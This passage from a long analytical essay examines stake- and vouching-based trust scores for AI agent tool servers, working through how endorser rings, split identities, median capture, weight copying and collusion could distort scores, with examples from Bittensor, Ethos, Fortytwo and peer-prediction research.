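A server with full marks for stake, vouching and provenance, and none for behaviour or reports, scores 30 + 25 + 15 = 70. That clears the threshold of 60 for writing data and opening files, even with the worst possible record. A server with full marks for behaviour, provenance and reports, but no stake and no endorsers, scores only 45, which is enough for read-only lookups but not for writing data. Behaviour matters more at the threshold of 85 for payments, but a server with full marks for everything else needs only 5 of the 20 behaviour points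 to reach it.

The real formula may prevent this, for example by capping the score of any server with a bad record. In the companion design, Carroll requires activity in several areas for the highest levels of access, so that strength in one area can't make up for no activity in another. The rules for tool servers don't include this requirement.

Under the same assumptions, a slash would also lower the server's score. Suppose the operator's $1,000 and the endorser's $200 earned full marks, and that marks fall in proportion to the money. After the 40% slash, the stake part drops from 30 points to 18 and the vouching part from 25 to 20. The server's score falls from 70 to 53, so its tools can no longer write data without a prompt. If the operator then stakes another $400, the score rises to 65. Unless scorers also deduct points for the slash itself, the operator can therefore restore the tools'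 permission to write without a prompt for $400.

### What vouching should achieve

Vouching lets people who may know whether a server's operator is honest, such as a former colleague or a long-standing customer, contribute that knowledge to the score. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) explains that when people willingly risk their own reputation for someone, others infer that they have real experience of that person. In Carroll's version, endorsers also risk money, which should make them check a server before vouching for it and keep watching it afterwards. In AgentVouch, a similar project, agents vouch for each other with USDC, a stablecoin worth a dollar, and lose it if the agent they vouched for turns malicious.

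How careful endorsers are will depend on what they earn. Percival Labs advertises a return of 8–20% a year for people who stake money behind an agent, which is $16 to $40 on a $200 vouch. If a slash takes 20% of the stake, it costs the endorser $40. At the 8% rate, the endorser then breaks even on a server with a 40% chance of a slash each year (0.4 × $40 = $16). If the endorser could safely earn 4% elsewhere, the break-even chance is still 20%. A slash would also hurt the endorser's reputation, and endorsers may never receive the advertised returns. But if actual returns are close to those advertised, a 20% penalty won't make endorsers very careful.

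A heavier penalty would be a stronger deterrent. If the endorser stood to lose the whole $200, the most the sister design allows, the break-even chance at 8% would fall from 40% to 8%. But it would also put off honest endorsers, especially those who earn little or nothing from vouching. Operators can be slashed for carelessness as well as dishonesty, and an endorser can't stop an operator from missing the 72-hour deadline for a vulnerability while on holiday. Cautious endorsers would probably stick to large, established companies, and a new server with an honest but unknown operator would struggle to earn any of the 25 points.

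Shared penalties also discourage endorsers from reporting operators they have vouched for. An endorser may be the first to notice that an operator has turned dishonest. To request the slash, they would have to put up $40 in collateral, and if the jury agreed, they would lose $40 of their own vouch. It would be cheaper to withdraw the vouch without reporting anything. Exempting endorsers who report the problem would remove this penalty, but the rules don't do this.

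### Rings of endorsers

Suppose three operators agree to vouch for one another. Each of their servers has 48 points before any vouching and receives enough money from the other two to earn full marks for vouching if the endorsers' scores were 100. The design scales each vouch by the endorser's score, so assume that a score of 48 gives a vouch 48% of its full effect.

Each server then gains 0.48 × 25 = 12 points and rises to 60. These higher scores make their endorsements count for more, so the servers rise to 63. The scores settle where s = 48 + 0.25s, which gives s = 64. All three servers are now above the threshold of 60, although nobody outside the ring has endorsed them. The operators lose money only if a jury slashes one of them, which gives all three a reason to keep quiet about any misconduct.

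The sister design bans circular vouching of any length, but the rules for tool servers don't. A ban would stop this ring, but it wouldn't stop one operator from creating five keys that all vouch for the same server, because the server never vouches back. It would prevent two honest companies that know each other's work from endorsing each other. As the network grew, it would also block longer loops that strangers formed by accident.

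Ethos, a reputation system for cryptocurrency users, provides some evidence of reciprocal vouching. It has been live since January 2025, according to Blockworks' *Project & Team*. Users' scores rise when they vouch for each other. In *Dynamic Vouch Rebalancing for Projects in Ethos Network*, saltburne.eth complained that users therefore avoided vouching for projects, which rarely vouch in return. This is one user's account, but a vote on the resulting proposal succeeded. If the account is right, people were vouching for whoever would vouch for them, whether or not they knew much about them.

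Ethos has a similar problem with reviews. It already gave less weight to reviews that two users had given each other, and *EIP 14* (serpintaxt.ethos-labs.eth) proposed extending this to rings of three and four users, which would still not catch a ring of five.

Ethos began with the opposite rule to Carroll's on shared penalties. Its *The 4 Mechanics of Onchain Credibility* assured users that they wouldn't lose the money behind a vouch if the other person launched a scam. Voters later approved benwalther.eth's proposal in *EIP-3.1*. When a user is slashed, people who have vouched for or positively reviewed that user now lose some of their own reputation score, but not money. Reviewers lose 10% of the slashed amount. The proposals don't show whether this made anyone more careful.

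Another defence is to limit the total weight of one person's endorsements. *Solidago* (2022) describes the scoring system of Tournesol, a platform where users recommend videos. With unlimited vouches, a malicious user could gain unlimited influence by vouching for fake accounts. Dividing a single vouch among everyone a user endorses would prevent this, but a second endorsement would halve the value of the first, making people reluctant to endorse anyone else. Tournesol instead treats every user as having also vouched for a dummy account that counts as five people. A user's first endorsement is then worth one sixth of a vouch. After a second endorsement, each is worth one seventh, so the first loses little, and the total stays below one vouch however many accounts the user endorses.

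In Carroll's design, each vouch needs its own stake, so an endorser's money should limit how many vouches they can make. But if an endorser can authorise the same $200 for ten different servers, the scores will reflect $2,000 of support when only $200 is at stake.

### A common format for rival scores

If rival scorers publish their own scores, clients need a common way to read them. Carroll's *MCP-T* proposes a "trust extension" to the Model Context Protocol that defines how to express a trust score. It has nine default dimensions of trust, lets scorers add their own, and covers how to send scores over different protocols. It leaves the calculation to each scorer, who decides what evidence to collect and how to weigh it.

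Two scorers could therefore both follow the specification while one gave the invoice server 85 and the other 40. Shared names for the dimensions should avoid some of the confusion that free-text tags cause in ERC-8004, and a client could see where the two scorers disagreed. But scorers may still measure different things under the same name.

MCP-T is at version 0.2.0. The project's page, Percival Labs' *MCP-T*, lists only one implementation, the company's own Vouch. It describes the specification as "being submitted" to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops identity standards. In July 2026, the relevant working group's page, Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Trusted AI Agents*, listed six repositories, none of them for MCP-T, but the foundation may not have dealt with a submission yet.

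MCP-I, the identity standard that MCP-T is meant to complement, is further along. Vouched, a different company despite the similar name, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) in March 2026. According to DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, it is now called KYA-OS and has a task force with members from several organisations. There is no public sign of similar support for MCP-T.

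## Does weighting reports by stake stop fake identities?

Under Carroll's rules, a reporter's stake is only an entry requirement, and the weight of a report depends on the reporter's trust score. If the minimum stake were $50, someone with $1,000 could back one reporter or twenty. The natural remedy is to weight each report by the reporter's stake. Twenty fake identities then count no more than one honest person with the same total stake, but only if weight is exactly proportional to stake. Even then, an attacker with more money than the honest reporters can still outweigh them.

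### Splitting and pooling

Suppose a stake of s gives a report a weight of s^a, where the designer chooses the exponent a. A reporter who divides s equally among k identities can send k reports, each with a weight of (s/k)^a. Their total weight is

k × (s/k)^a = k^(1−a) × s^a

Splitting therefore multiplies the reporter's weight by k^(1−a). If a is below 1, this multiplier is greater than 1, so a reporter gains weight by creating fake identities. If a is above 1, splitting reduces the reporter's weight, but separate reporters gain weight by pooling their money in one identity. Only a = 1 gives no advantage to either splitting or pooling.

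| Exponent a | Weight of 100 units in one identity | Weight of 100 units in 100 identities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one identity, one vote) | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 10 | 100 |
| 1 (proportional) | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (square) | 10,000 | 100 |

Any formula that doesn't weight reports in proportion to stake, whether or not it is a power of the stake, will sometimes reward splitting or pooling stakes. Neither tactic gains weight only if two stakes x and y weigh the same together as apart, so the weight f must satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The only functions that satisfy this and never fall as the stake grows are constant multiples of the stake.

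Designers still choose exponents below 1 to limit the influence of the rich. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) examined ten blockchains, found that a few validators (the participants who confirm transactions) held much of the weight, and proposed square-root weights. *FairWave* (2026), a newer blockchain design, also takes the square root of stake, but caps stake at ten times the minimum. A validator who splits the maximum stake among ten identities raises the total stake factor only from 1 to 3.16. However, stake makes up just 20% of a validator's score. The rest comes from uptime, reputation and speed, which each identity earns separately. Ten small validators with full marks for these would have a combined score of 8.63, compared with 1 for a single large one, though their owner would have to keep all ten running.

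Moradi and Rouhani (2026), in *An Incentive-Aligned Trust-Centric Coordination Layer for Heterogeneous Blockchain Interoperability*, use a logarithm, which favours splitting even more. Their design weights relays, which carry messages between blockchains, by this formula:

weight = T × (ω + (1 − ω) × log(1 + S) / log(1 + S_max))

T is the relay's trust score, S its stake, S_max the largest stake and ω the share of the weight that does not depend on stake. If the largest stake is 10,000 units and ω is zero, a relay with that stake and a trust score of 1 has a weight of 1. If its owner splits the stake equally among 100 relays with the same trust score, each has a weight of about 0.5, and together they have 50. If ω is 0.5, the total rises to 75, because half of each relay's weight does not depend on stake.

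Moradi and Rouhani acknowledge that their formula "does not inherently prevent stake-splitting attacks". They rely instead on a minimum deposit for each relay and the time it takes to earn trust. The wait offers limited protection, because 100 relays can earn trust at the same time, as quickly as one. The system also lowers the trust of relays that agree with the others unusually often, so the owner of 100 relays would have to make them disagree sometimes.

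A minimum deposit limits how much an attacker can gain by splitting a stake. If each identity needs at least m, an attacker with stake s can open at most s/m of them, and the gain from splitting is at most (s/m)^(1−a). With square-root weights and a $100 minimum, $10,000 has a weight of 100 in one identity and a total weight of 1,000 across a hundred. A $2,500 minimum would cut the gain from tenfold to twofold, but few people who use an invoice tool would lock up $2,500 to review it. Anyone who splits down to the minimum also gets weight proportional to their money again, so honest people who keep a larger stake in one identity have less influence per dollar.

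### Mean or median

Weighting reports in proportion to stake gives wealthier reporters more influence. One reporter who stakes $10,000 outweighs 99 customers who stake $100 each, even if the customers use the server daily and the wealthy reporter has never used it. The server's operator and its rivals are probably the most willing to stake large sums, because their income depends on the score. A customer who has used the server twice has little reason to stake anything.

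How far money can move a score depends on how the scorer combines the ratings. In a stake-weighted mean, every dollar staked moves the score a little. For a stake-weighted median, the scorer sorts the ratings from lowest to highest and picks the one at which the running total of stakes reaches half of all the stake.

Suppose the invoice server's ten honest reporters, whose ratings run from 76 to 83 with an average of 80, have staked $2,000 each. An attacker then stakes money behind a rating of 100:

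| Attacker's stake | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | 80 |
| $6,667 | 85 | 81 |
| $19,000 | 89.7 | 83 |
| $20,001 | 90 | 100 |

With the mean, an attacker who holds a quarter of the total stake can raise the server's score to 85, the threshold for payments in Carroll's design. With the median, the attacker can barely raise the score with less than half the stake, but controls it completely after reaching half. Both results are the same however many keys the attacker splits the stake across.

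### What a majority costs

To capture the median, the attacker therefore needs slightly more than the $20,000 that honest reporters have staked. But a stake is a deposit, and an attacker who loses none of it pays only for the use of the money. At 5% interest a year, holding $20,000 for a week costs 20,000 × 0.05 × 7/365, or about $19. That is far more than the fee for a rating on ERC-8004, but still very little for a server that handles companies' invoices.

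A longer lock-in makes the attack only slightly more expensive. If a stake counted only after 90 days, the interest would come to $247. Penalties can add far more to the cost. With a 10% chance of losing half the stake, the attacker's expected loss is about $1,000.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of the infrastructure for transactions between agents, give a condition for such penalties to work. Suppose an attacker needs t false approvals, each backed by a bond b, and each has a probability q of actually costing the attacker that bond. The attack doesn't pay if

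b > g / (t × q)

where g is the attacker's gain. If the attack needs three false approvals and would earn $600, and the chance of a penalty is 20%, each bond has to exceed $1,000. If the chance falls to 2%, the bond has to exceed $10,000, and if nobody ever enforces the penalty, no bond is large enough. The condition covers attackers who own the voting seats and those who bribe whoever does. Sun and colleagues point out that for subjective tasks there may be no evidence to support any penalty at all.

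An attacker with a majority of the stake can make q zero. Suppose the system slashes everyone whose rating is more than 15 points from the median. Once the attacker has $20,001 behind a rating of 100, the median is 100. The attacker's rating matches it, but all ten honest reporters are at least 17 points away and lose money. Letting jurors decide helps only if they come from outside the group of reporters. If the system draws them from that group by stake, the attacker's keys will fill about half the seats. Penalizing a majority requires evidence that doesn't depend on the vote, such as a tool definition that the server itself has signed.

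### Absent, borrowed and reused stake

The $20,000 in this example is only the stake of people who rated the invoice server. Reporters across the system may have staked $500,000, but those who never used this server don't count towards its score. The attacker then needs less than 4% of all the stake. Unless the system ties each stake to one server, the attacker can also use the same money to rate 100 servers with few reviews in the same week, which brings the interest down to 19 cents per server.

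A scorer could withhold a server's score until reporters with a combined stake of, say, $100,000 had rated it. This would make an attack five times as expensive, but it would also leave most servers without a score if reports are as sparse as they are on ERC-8004.

An attacker doesn't have to own the money either. Some systems let people delegate their stake to someone who votes on their behalf and shares the rewards. Delegation lets people who have no time to test servers support honest reporters, but it also lets voters risk other people's money. An attacker who attracts $19,000 from delegators by offering a generous share of the rewards needs only about $1,000 of their own, and the delegators would bear most of any slash.

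### How Bittensor combines scores

Bittensor, a network that pays people to provide AI services, has used stake-weighted scores on a large scale for years. It is divided into subnets, each for one kind of task. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Miners do the work, and validators score it. Miners as a group receive 41% of the new TAO (the network's currency) that goes to a subnet, validators receive another 41%, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

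Validators report on services that they have tested themselves, so their position is close to that of staked reporters on tool servers. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how the network combines their scores:

- Each validator divides its approval among the miners, for example 10% to one miner and 12% to another.
- For each miner, the network finds the highest figure that validators with at least half of the stake support. This is the stake-weighted median.
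- It cuts any higher figure down to the median.
- It adds up the resulting figures, weighted by stake, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.

Suppose three validators have 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, and give a miner 10%, 12% and 10%. The median is 10%, and the miner's total is 10. If the third validator raises its figure to 60% to help the miner, the median rises to 12%, the network cuts the 60% to 12%, and the total is 11.2 (without the cut it would have been 23.2). If the third validator instead gives the miner nothing, the median stays at 10%, but the total falls to 7.5. This is consistent with Bittensor's statement that a minority can't lower the consensus figure for an honest miner. But the payment depends on the total, so the rule protects miners much better against inflated scores for a rival than against unfairly low scores for themselves.

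A validator whose figures are above the median also loses some of its "bonds", which determine its future rewards. Bittensor calls this slashing, but the formulas don't reduce the staked money. A minority that attacks therefore loses only income.

This protection depends on honest validators holding most of the stake. A group with 55% of the stake could give a rival miner a zero, which would make the median zero, and the network would cut everyone else's figures for that miner to zero. Honest validators who had rated the miner highly would lose rewards for being above the median. Bittensor also reports that honest disagreement weakens the protection. In its simulations, honest validators with 60% of the stake could keep their share if honest miners produced 60% of the value and validators' figures didn't vary. When the figures varied by 40% around the average, honest miners had to produce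 73% of the value. A similar system for tool servers would probably work better for uptime, where honest reporters mostly agree, than for the quality of search results.

The majority needed is also only a majority of active stake. Bittensor's *Validating* explains that the network ignores the stake of any validator that hasn't submitted scores in roughly the last 5,000 blocks. To vote, a validator needs a stake worth around 1,000 TAO (TAO traded at about $345 in March 2026) and has to be among the largest in its subnet, usually the top 128. Stake from delegators counts towards both requirements.

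### Who holds the stake?

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because most of the wallets belong to miners, who don't score anyone else. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One owner may also have several wallets, which would make control even more concentrated, while a large validator's stake may come from thousands of delegators who could take it elsewhere. The data end just before an upgrade in February 2025 that changed how stake works in the subnets, so today's concentration may be different.

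Lui and Sun also compared stake with rewards. For validators, the correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.95. For miners, the correlation between rewards and the trust that validators placed in their work was only 0.10 to 0.30, so good work affected income less than it should in a system meant to reward it.

To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that the network counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to the recorded stakes, a majority required about 20% of wallets instead of 1–2%. Taking a root or logarithm of each stake only doubled or tripled the number of wallets needed.

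But the calculation assumes that large holders don't split their money between wallets. A cap is another formula that rewards splitting, since someone with twenty times the capped amount could recover all of their influence by using twenty wallets. Bittensor's limit on the number of validators might not prevent this. Each of the twenty wallets would still hold more than most others in the subnet, so all twenty would probably win places and push out small validators.

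### Validators who copy

Bittensor pays validators more when they agree with the consensus, which gives them a reason to copy it. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used to wait for everyone's scores to appear, calculate the stake-weighted median and submit that as their own. They saved the cost of testing miners. They also earned more per unit of stake than any honest validator, because honest validators sometimes disagree with the median.

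Copying makes a takeover cheaper. Suppose that $12,000 of the $20,000 behind the invoice server's ratings belongs to reporters who wait for the others and copy the median. The other $8,000 belongs to reporters who test the server. An attacker who stakes $8,001 sets the median among the early reports, and the copiers then add their $12,000 to the attacker's side.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper, proposed keeping scores secret for a time. Bittensor has since adopted this approach, and Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the launch of version 3.0 to December 2024. Validators previously had to reveal their own scores, and copiers abused the system by revealing theirs only when it helped them. Validators now submit encrypted scores, which the network decrypts automatically after a delay, so copiers have to work from old scores.

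Bittensor warns that the delay works only if miners' rankings change in the meantime. This is a serious weakness for tool servers, because most honest reports would repeat the previous ones, saying that the server is up and its description hasn't changed. A copier who submits yesterday's report would be right almost every day but would miss a rug pull, which is when users most need a fresh observation.

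It is unclear how much copying remains. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking service calling the difference in returns between copiers and other validators "now negligible", but the service was promoting its own method of avoiding copiers. No independent measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. Lui and Sun mention the problem without measuring it, and suggest discouraging copying by basing more of validators' rewards on their "validator trust" score. That would probably encourage copying instead, because the score measures agreement with the median, which copiers maximise.

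### Fake identities and real allies

Sun and colleagues compared the documented guarantees of 12 systems and standards, along with several older designs, and assessed resistance to Sybil attacks (the use of fake identities) and to collusion separately. Kleros, a blockchain-based court, limits what extra identities can gain, unlike a plain registry such as ERC-8004. It draws jurors in proportion to stake, so splitting a stake among several identities does not change the total chance of selection. Sun and colleagues give Bittensor credit only for the validators it admits, because its ranking by stake excludes everyone else.

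A system passes the survey's test for collusion if no group up to a stated size can raise its members' combined expected gain by more than a stated amount. Bittensor's documents state a limit on how much honest validators can lose under certain conditions, but Sun and colleagues found no limit on how much colluders could gain. The strongest of the older designs are auctions that remain fair when one bidder uses several names, but even these have a proven limit only for one participant acting alone.

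Proportional weights also fail to prevent collusion. They remove the advantage of inventing 300 reporters, but the median is the same whether the $20,001 belongs to one attacker or to ten real companies that have agreed on what to report.

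## What does agreement between reporters prove?

Suppose three reporters all claim that the invoice server has begun asking for bank passwords. Each wrongly accuses 5% of honest servers. If their errors are independent, meaning that one reporter's mistake makes another's no more likely, the chance that all three are wrong about an honest server is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But if a shared fault makes all three wrongly accuse the same 1% of honest servers, joint errors are about 80 times as likely. Extra reporters help only if they don't have the same fault. With ten reporters, the chance of a joint error falls to about 1 in 10 trillion if their errors are independent, but stays at 1% if they share the fault.

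The difference matters most when hostile servers are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million servers steal passwords, and the three reporters detect every one. If the reporters' errors are independent, all three will accuse the 1,000 hostile servers and about 125 honest ones, so 89% of their joint accusations will be true. With the shared fault, all three will accuse the 1,000 hostile servers and about 10,000 honest ones, so only 9% will be true.

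### Where shared errors come from

Carroll's design gives more weight to an observation when other clients independently report the same thing. But reporters who don't know each other can still share a fault.

| What the reporters share | How it could mislead all of them | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One company applies the same settings, or wants the same result | Compare funding, registration and payment records |
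| Software | A bug makes an unchanged tool definition look new | Repeat the test with a different client |
| Network route | A broken connection makes a working server look dead | Repeat the test from another provider's network |
| Judging model | One language model misreads a harmless description as a hidden instruction | Give the same text to another developer's model |

There is little evidence on how much a shared judging model matters. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's network of computers, or nodes, that run language models to answer the same question and then rank one another's answers. The main test used about 35 nodes but only three models. When a single model did all the ranking, accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions fell from 84.9% to 82.4%, or about five questions. Variety among the judges may help a little, but the paper gives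 no margin of error for this comparison, and the researchers didn't measure how often the judges made the same mistake.

A scorer could measure how often reporters err together by sending them, without warning, to control servers whose behaviour it knows. Two independent reporters who are each wrong 5% of the time should both err on two or three of 1,000 tests. If a fault they share affects 1% of tests, and each is still wrong 5% of the time overall, they should both err on 11 or 12. Finding no joint errors is less informative. If three reporters never all err on the same test in 1,000 tests, the scorer can be fairly confident that shared faults affect less than 0.3% of cases, but that limit is still 24 times the rate at which three independent reporters would all err.

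Control servers also reveal only the faults they happen to trigger, and they won't expose reporters who are paid to lie, because nobody is paying them to lie about a control server. Until a scorer has better evidence, it could count all reporters with the same owner or software as one. This would discard some good evidence, since two customers who use the same popular client may have had separate experiences.

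### Catching colluders by how often they agree

Colluders agree more often than chance would suggest, so a scorer might look for pairs with unusually high agreement. Fortytwo's rule for this starts with the share of rounds in which one node ranks another node's answer in the top half:

c = rounds in which node i ranked node j in the top half / rounds in which both took part

If rankings were random, the average value of c among N nodes would be N / (2(N − 1)), or about 51% for 35 nodes. Larin and colleagues typically set the threshold at 1.2 times this average, which is 62% here. Above the threshold, they multiply the suspected colluder's reputation weight by

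exp(−λ × (c − threshold))

where λ is typically between 10 and 20.

But the penalty can also affect accurate nodes, because they agree too. Suppose one node usually gives excellent answers, and another is a good judge that ranks those answers in the top half in 90% of rounds. The penalty cuts the weight to 6% of its original value if λ is 10, and to less than half a percent if λ is 20. Fortytwo also raises a node's reputation when its rankings match the final consensus, so the same behaviour can both earn the good judge reputation and trigger the penalty.

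Colluders can stay just below the threshold. If a node's answers belong in the top half in only 20% of rounds, an ally can rank them there in 61% without any penalty. The pair can also save their false rankings for the rounds with the largest rewards.

The same problem would arise with tool servers. Suppose reporters say whether each server is sound or faulty, and half of the servers are faulty. Two reporters who guess will agree 50% of the time, so the threshold would be 60%. Two independent reporters who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With λ at 10, the penalty would work like this:

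| Pair of reporters | Agreement | Weight they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Both guess | 50% | 100% |
| Both right 70% of the time | 58% | 100% |
| Both right 80% of the time | 68% | 45% |
| Both right 95% of the time | 90.5% | 5% |
| Colluders who always agree | 100% | 2% |
| Colluders who vary their answers | 60% | 100% |

The most accurate reporters lose nearly as much weight as the least careful colluders, while guessers and careful colluders lose none. A higher threshold would protect accurate reporters, but it would also let colluders agree more often without losing weight.

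Comparing mistakes would be better. Two honest reporters who are each right 95% of the time should make the same mistake in only 0.25% of cases. If one copies the other, they will share every mistake, which is 5% of cases. Counting mistakes requires the right answers, which again must come from control servers or from faults that someone later confirmed. Even this method catches only habitual colluders, because two reporters who lie only about the server whose operator pays them share just one suspicious error.

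Larin and colleagues write that, in their simulations, an attacker with several identities could not profit when λ was above 10 and joining the network cost much more than taking part. They don't describe the set-up or give the results. Their formula for the attacker's revenue also leaves out the threshold, so it penalises even ordinary agreement. At a c of 51%, having one ally would cut a node's income by more than 99%. Almost any attack would look unprofitable under that formula, and so would honest work if the network applied it to everyone. In a separate test, accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes gave random or hostile rankings. That result is encouraging for the network as a whole, but it doesn't show that the penalty distinguishes colluders from good judges.

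### Can reporters earn money for the truth when nobody can check it?

Many observations can't be checked later. If a call to the invoice server failed at 3:02 this morning, nobody can repeat that call. One approach is peer prediction, which pays a reporter according to how well their report predicts what another reporter will say. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced it for product ratings in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*.

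Simply paying reporters to agree doesn't work. In an example from a 2004 draft by Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good and half are bad. Applied to servers, their numbers mean that a call to a good server works 85% of the time and a call to a bad one works 45% of the time. Suppose your call fails. The server is now more likely to be bad, but the chance that the next reporter's call works is still

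(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.15 + 0.55) = 0.54

If you earn a dollar for matching the next report, you should say "worked", even though your call failed.

Peer prediction pays for an accurate forecast instead of for a match. The system converts your report into a forecast of what the other reporter will say. If you report "failed", it forecasts a 54% chance that the other reporter will say "worked". If you report "worked", the forecast is 71%. It then pays you by a scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average payment to whoever supplies the most accurate forecast. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. These logarithms are negative, so suppose the system adds $2 to each payment:

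| Your report | The other reporter says "worked" | The other reporter says "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Worked" | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| "Failed" | $1.38 | $1.23 |

If your call failed and the other reporter is honest, telling the truth earns you $1.31 on average (0.54 × $1.38 + 0.46 × $1.23), while saying "worked" earns $1.24. If your call worked, the truth earns $1.40 and a lie $1.33. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to lie.

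Unfortunately, it isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "worked", everyone earns $1.66 every time, compared with an average of $1.37 if everyone is honest. Nobody has a reason to break ranks, because saying "failed" would cut their own payment to $1.38. Everyone always saying "failed" is an equilibrium too, although it pays only $1.23. In both cases the reports carry no information about the server. (Jurors who earn money for voting with the majority face the same temptation.)

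### Bribes, effort and changing servers

In this example, a reporter loses only 7 cents by hiding a failed call, so an operator could buy a false report for 10 cents. The system can multiply all the payments without changing which report pays best, but it would have to multiply them by about 145 to withstand a $10 bribe. Even if it then subtracted a fixed amount to bring the lowest payment to zero, each honest report would cost nearly $90 on average, which is far too much for a report on whether an invoice tool answered.

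Reporters also lose little by skipping the test. A reporter who always says "worked" without calling the server earns $1.34 on average when the others are honest, about 2 cents less than one who does the test. If a test call costs 5 cents, the system has to more than double the payments to make testing worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prove that multiplying the payments by a large enough number always makes testing worthwhile, as long as the other reporters test the server and report honestly.

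Reporters can fund one another's payments, so the system doesn't need outside money. But an honest reporter then earns nothing on average and has little reason to take part. Some will also owe money after an unlucky result. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a bond in advance to stop those reporters from leaving without paying, which is close to requiring a stake.

The scheme also depends on knowing how often good and bad servers fail, and on everyone accepting those figures. Both are hard to achieve for a server with three reports. The scheme further assumes that quality stays the same. In a footnote, Miller and colleagues warn that sellers who vary their service over time could break the link between one rating and the next. A tool server's operator can change its code between two calls, or treat two reporters differently, so honest reporters may disagree for reasons that the payment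 formula doesn't account for.

### Using reports on many servers

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a way to remove the reward for always giving the same report. Their method uses several tasks together, such as reports on several servers. Reporters earn money for agreeing about the same server but lose money for agreeing across different servers, where their observations are unrelated.

With the same numbers as before, two honest reporters give the same report about one server 62.5% of the time. If one reports on the invoice server and the other on a translation server, their reports match 54.5% of the time, only because most calls work. If reporters gain a dollar for a match on the same server and lose a dollar for a match across different servers, honest reporters earn 62.5 − 54.5 = 8 cents on average. If everyone always says "worked", they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons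 and earn nothing.

When there are only two possible reports, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, according to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). But *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes a dishonest equilibrium that pays just as much. If all reporters swap the labels, saying "failed" when a call works and "worked" when it fails, they agree as often as before and still earn 8 cents. Reporters are unlikely to do this by accident, and a few control servers would expose it.

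Later methods extend the idea. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* covers reports with more than two values and guarantees that honest reporting pays more than any strategy of reporting without looking. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) aims for methods in which honesty pays best whatever the other reporters do. It builds on a scheme that pays two reporters for the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other.

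These results rest on assumptions that may not hold for tool servers. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) states that reporters must regard the tasks as similar in advance, but servers have public names and do very different jobs. Two reporters could agree to say "worked" for every server whose name starts with A to M and "failed" for the rest. If the names are evenly split, their reports would always match on the same server and match half the time on different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, they would earn 50 cents without calling any server, six times what honest reporters earn.

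The theory also usually assumes that a report about one task depends only on what the reporter saw in that task, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains. A reporter who keeps to a quota, such as one complaint in every ten reports, breaks this assumption.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* describes two of the cases Jurca and Faltings studied in which reporters coordinate. In the first, reporters can agree on a plan only before they make their observations, and they choose whichever equilibrium pays most. A designer can counter this by making honesty the best-paid equilibrium, which the paper achieves for the settings it considers. In the second, reporters share their observations with each other. Jurca and Faltings found that several equilibria always remain then, even if colluders can't pay each other, and left open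 whether honesty could still pay best.

The payment table above shows how reporters can earn more by comparing results before they report. If one reporter's call worked and the other's failed, honest reports would earn them $0.76 and $1.38, but they would earn $1.66 each by agreeing to say "worked". Automated reporters could exchange results in a fraction of a second, so a system for tool servers should probably assume that they will.

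### Waiting for evidence from people with no connection

Another option is to settle each report later, using evidence from people who have no link to the reporter. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, November 2026) develops this idea for MagMell, a network where anyone could publish a scientific paper. Nobody has built MagMell, and all the results come from simulations with invented data.

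An assessor in MagMell stakes reputation points on whether a paper will do better or worse than the system's forecast. The system later measures how much recognition the paper received, mainly from citations. It ignores recognition from the assessor's own research community and from anyone linked to the assessor by vouching or co-authorship. It also ignores other assessments of the paper, so assessors aren't rewarded for agreeing with each other.

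Suppose an assessor stakes 100 points on a paper with a forecast of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the outcome is 0.6. With Prost's suggested settings, and leaving out a small bonus for informative assessments, an assessor who praised the paper gains 0.3 × 0.4 × 100, or 12 points. One who criticised it loses 18, because the design multiplies losses from wrong criticism by 1.5. If possible gains and losses are otherwise equal, critics need to be right more than 60% of the time to gain points overall, compared with more than 50% for those who praise. Lost points disappear, so nobody gains from another assessor's mistake. If too little evidence arrives, the assessor gets the stake back.

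The main simulation had 1,500 established authors in ten communities. It ran for two years to build up a history, then two more to collect results, and Prost repeated it ten times for each set of rules. Each author read about one paper a week, mostly from their own community. Most assessors were honest, but 5% of authors formed a coalition that always praised its own members, and another 5% praised papers at random. The system settled assessments after 26 weeks if there had been at least ten reads by unconnected people.

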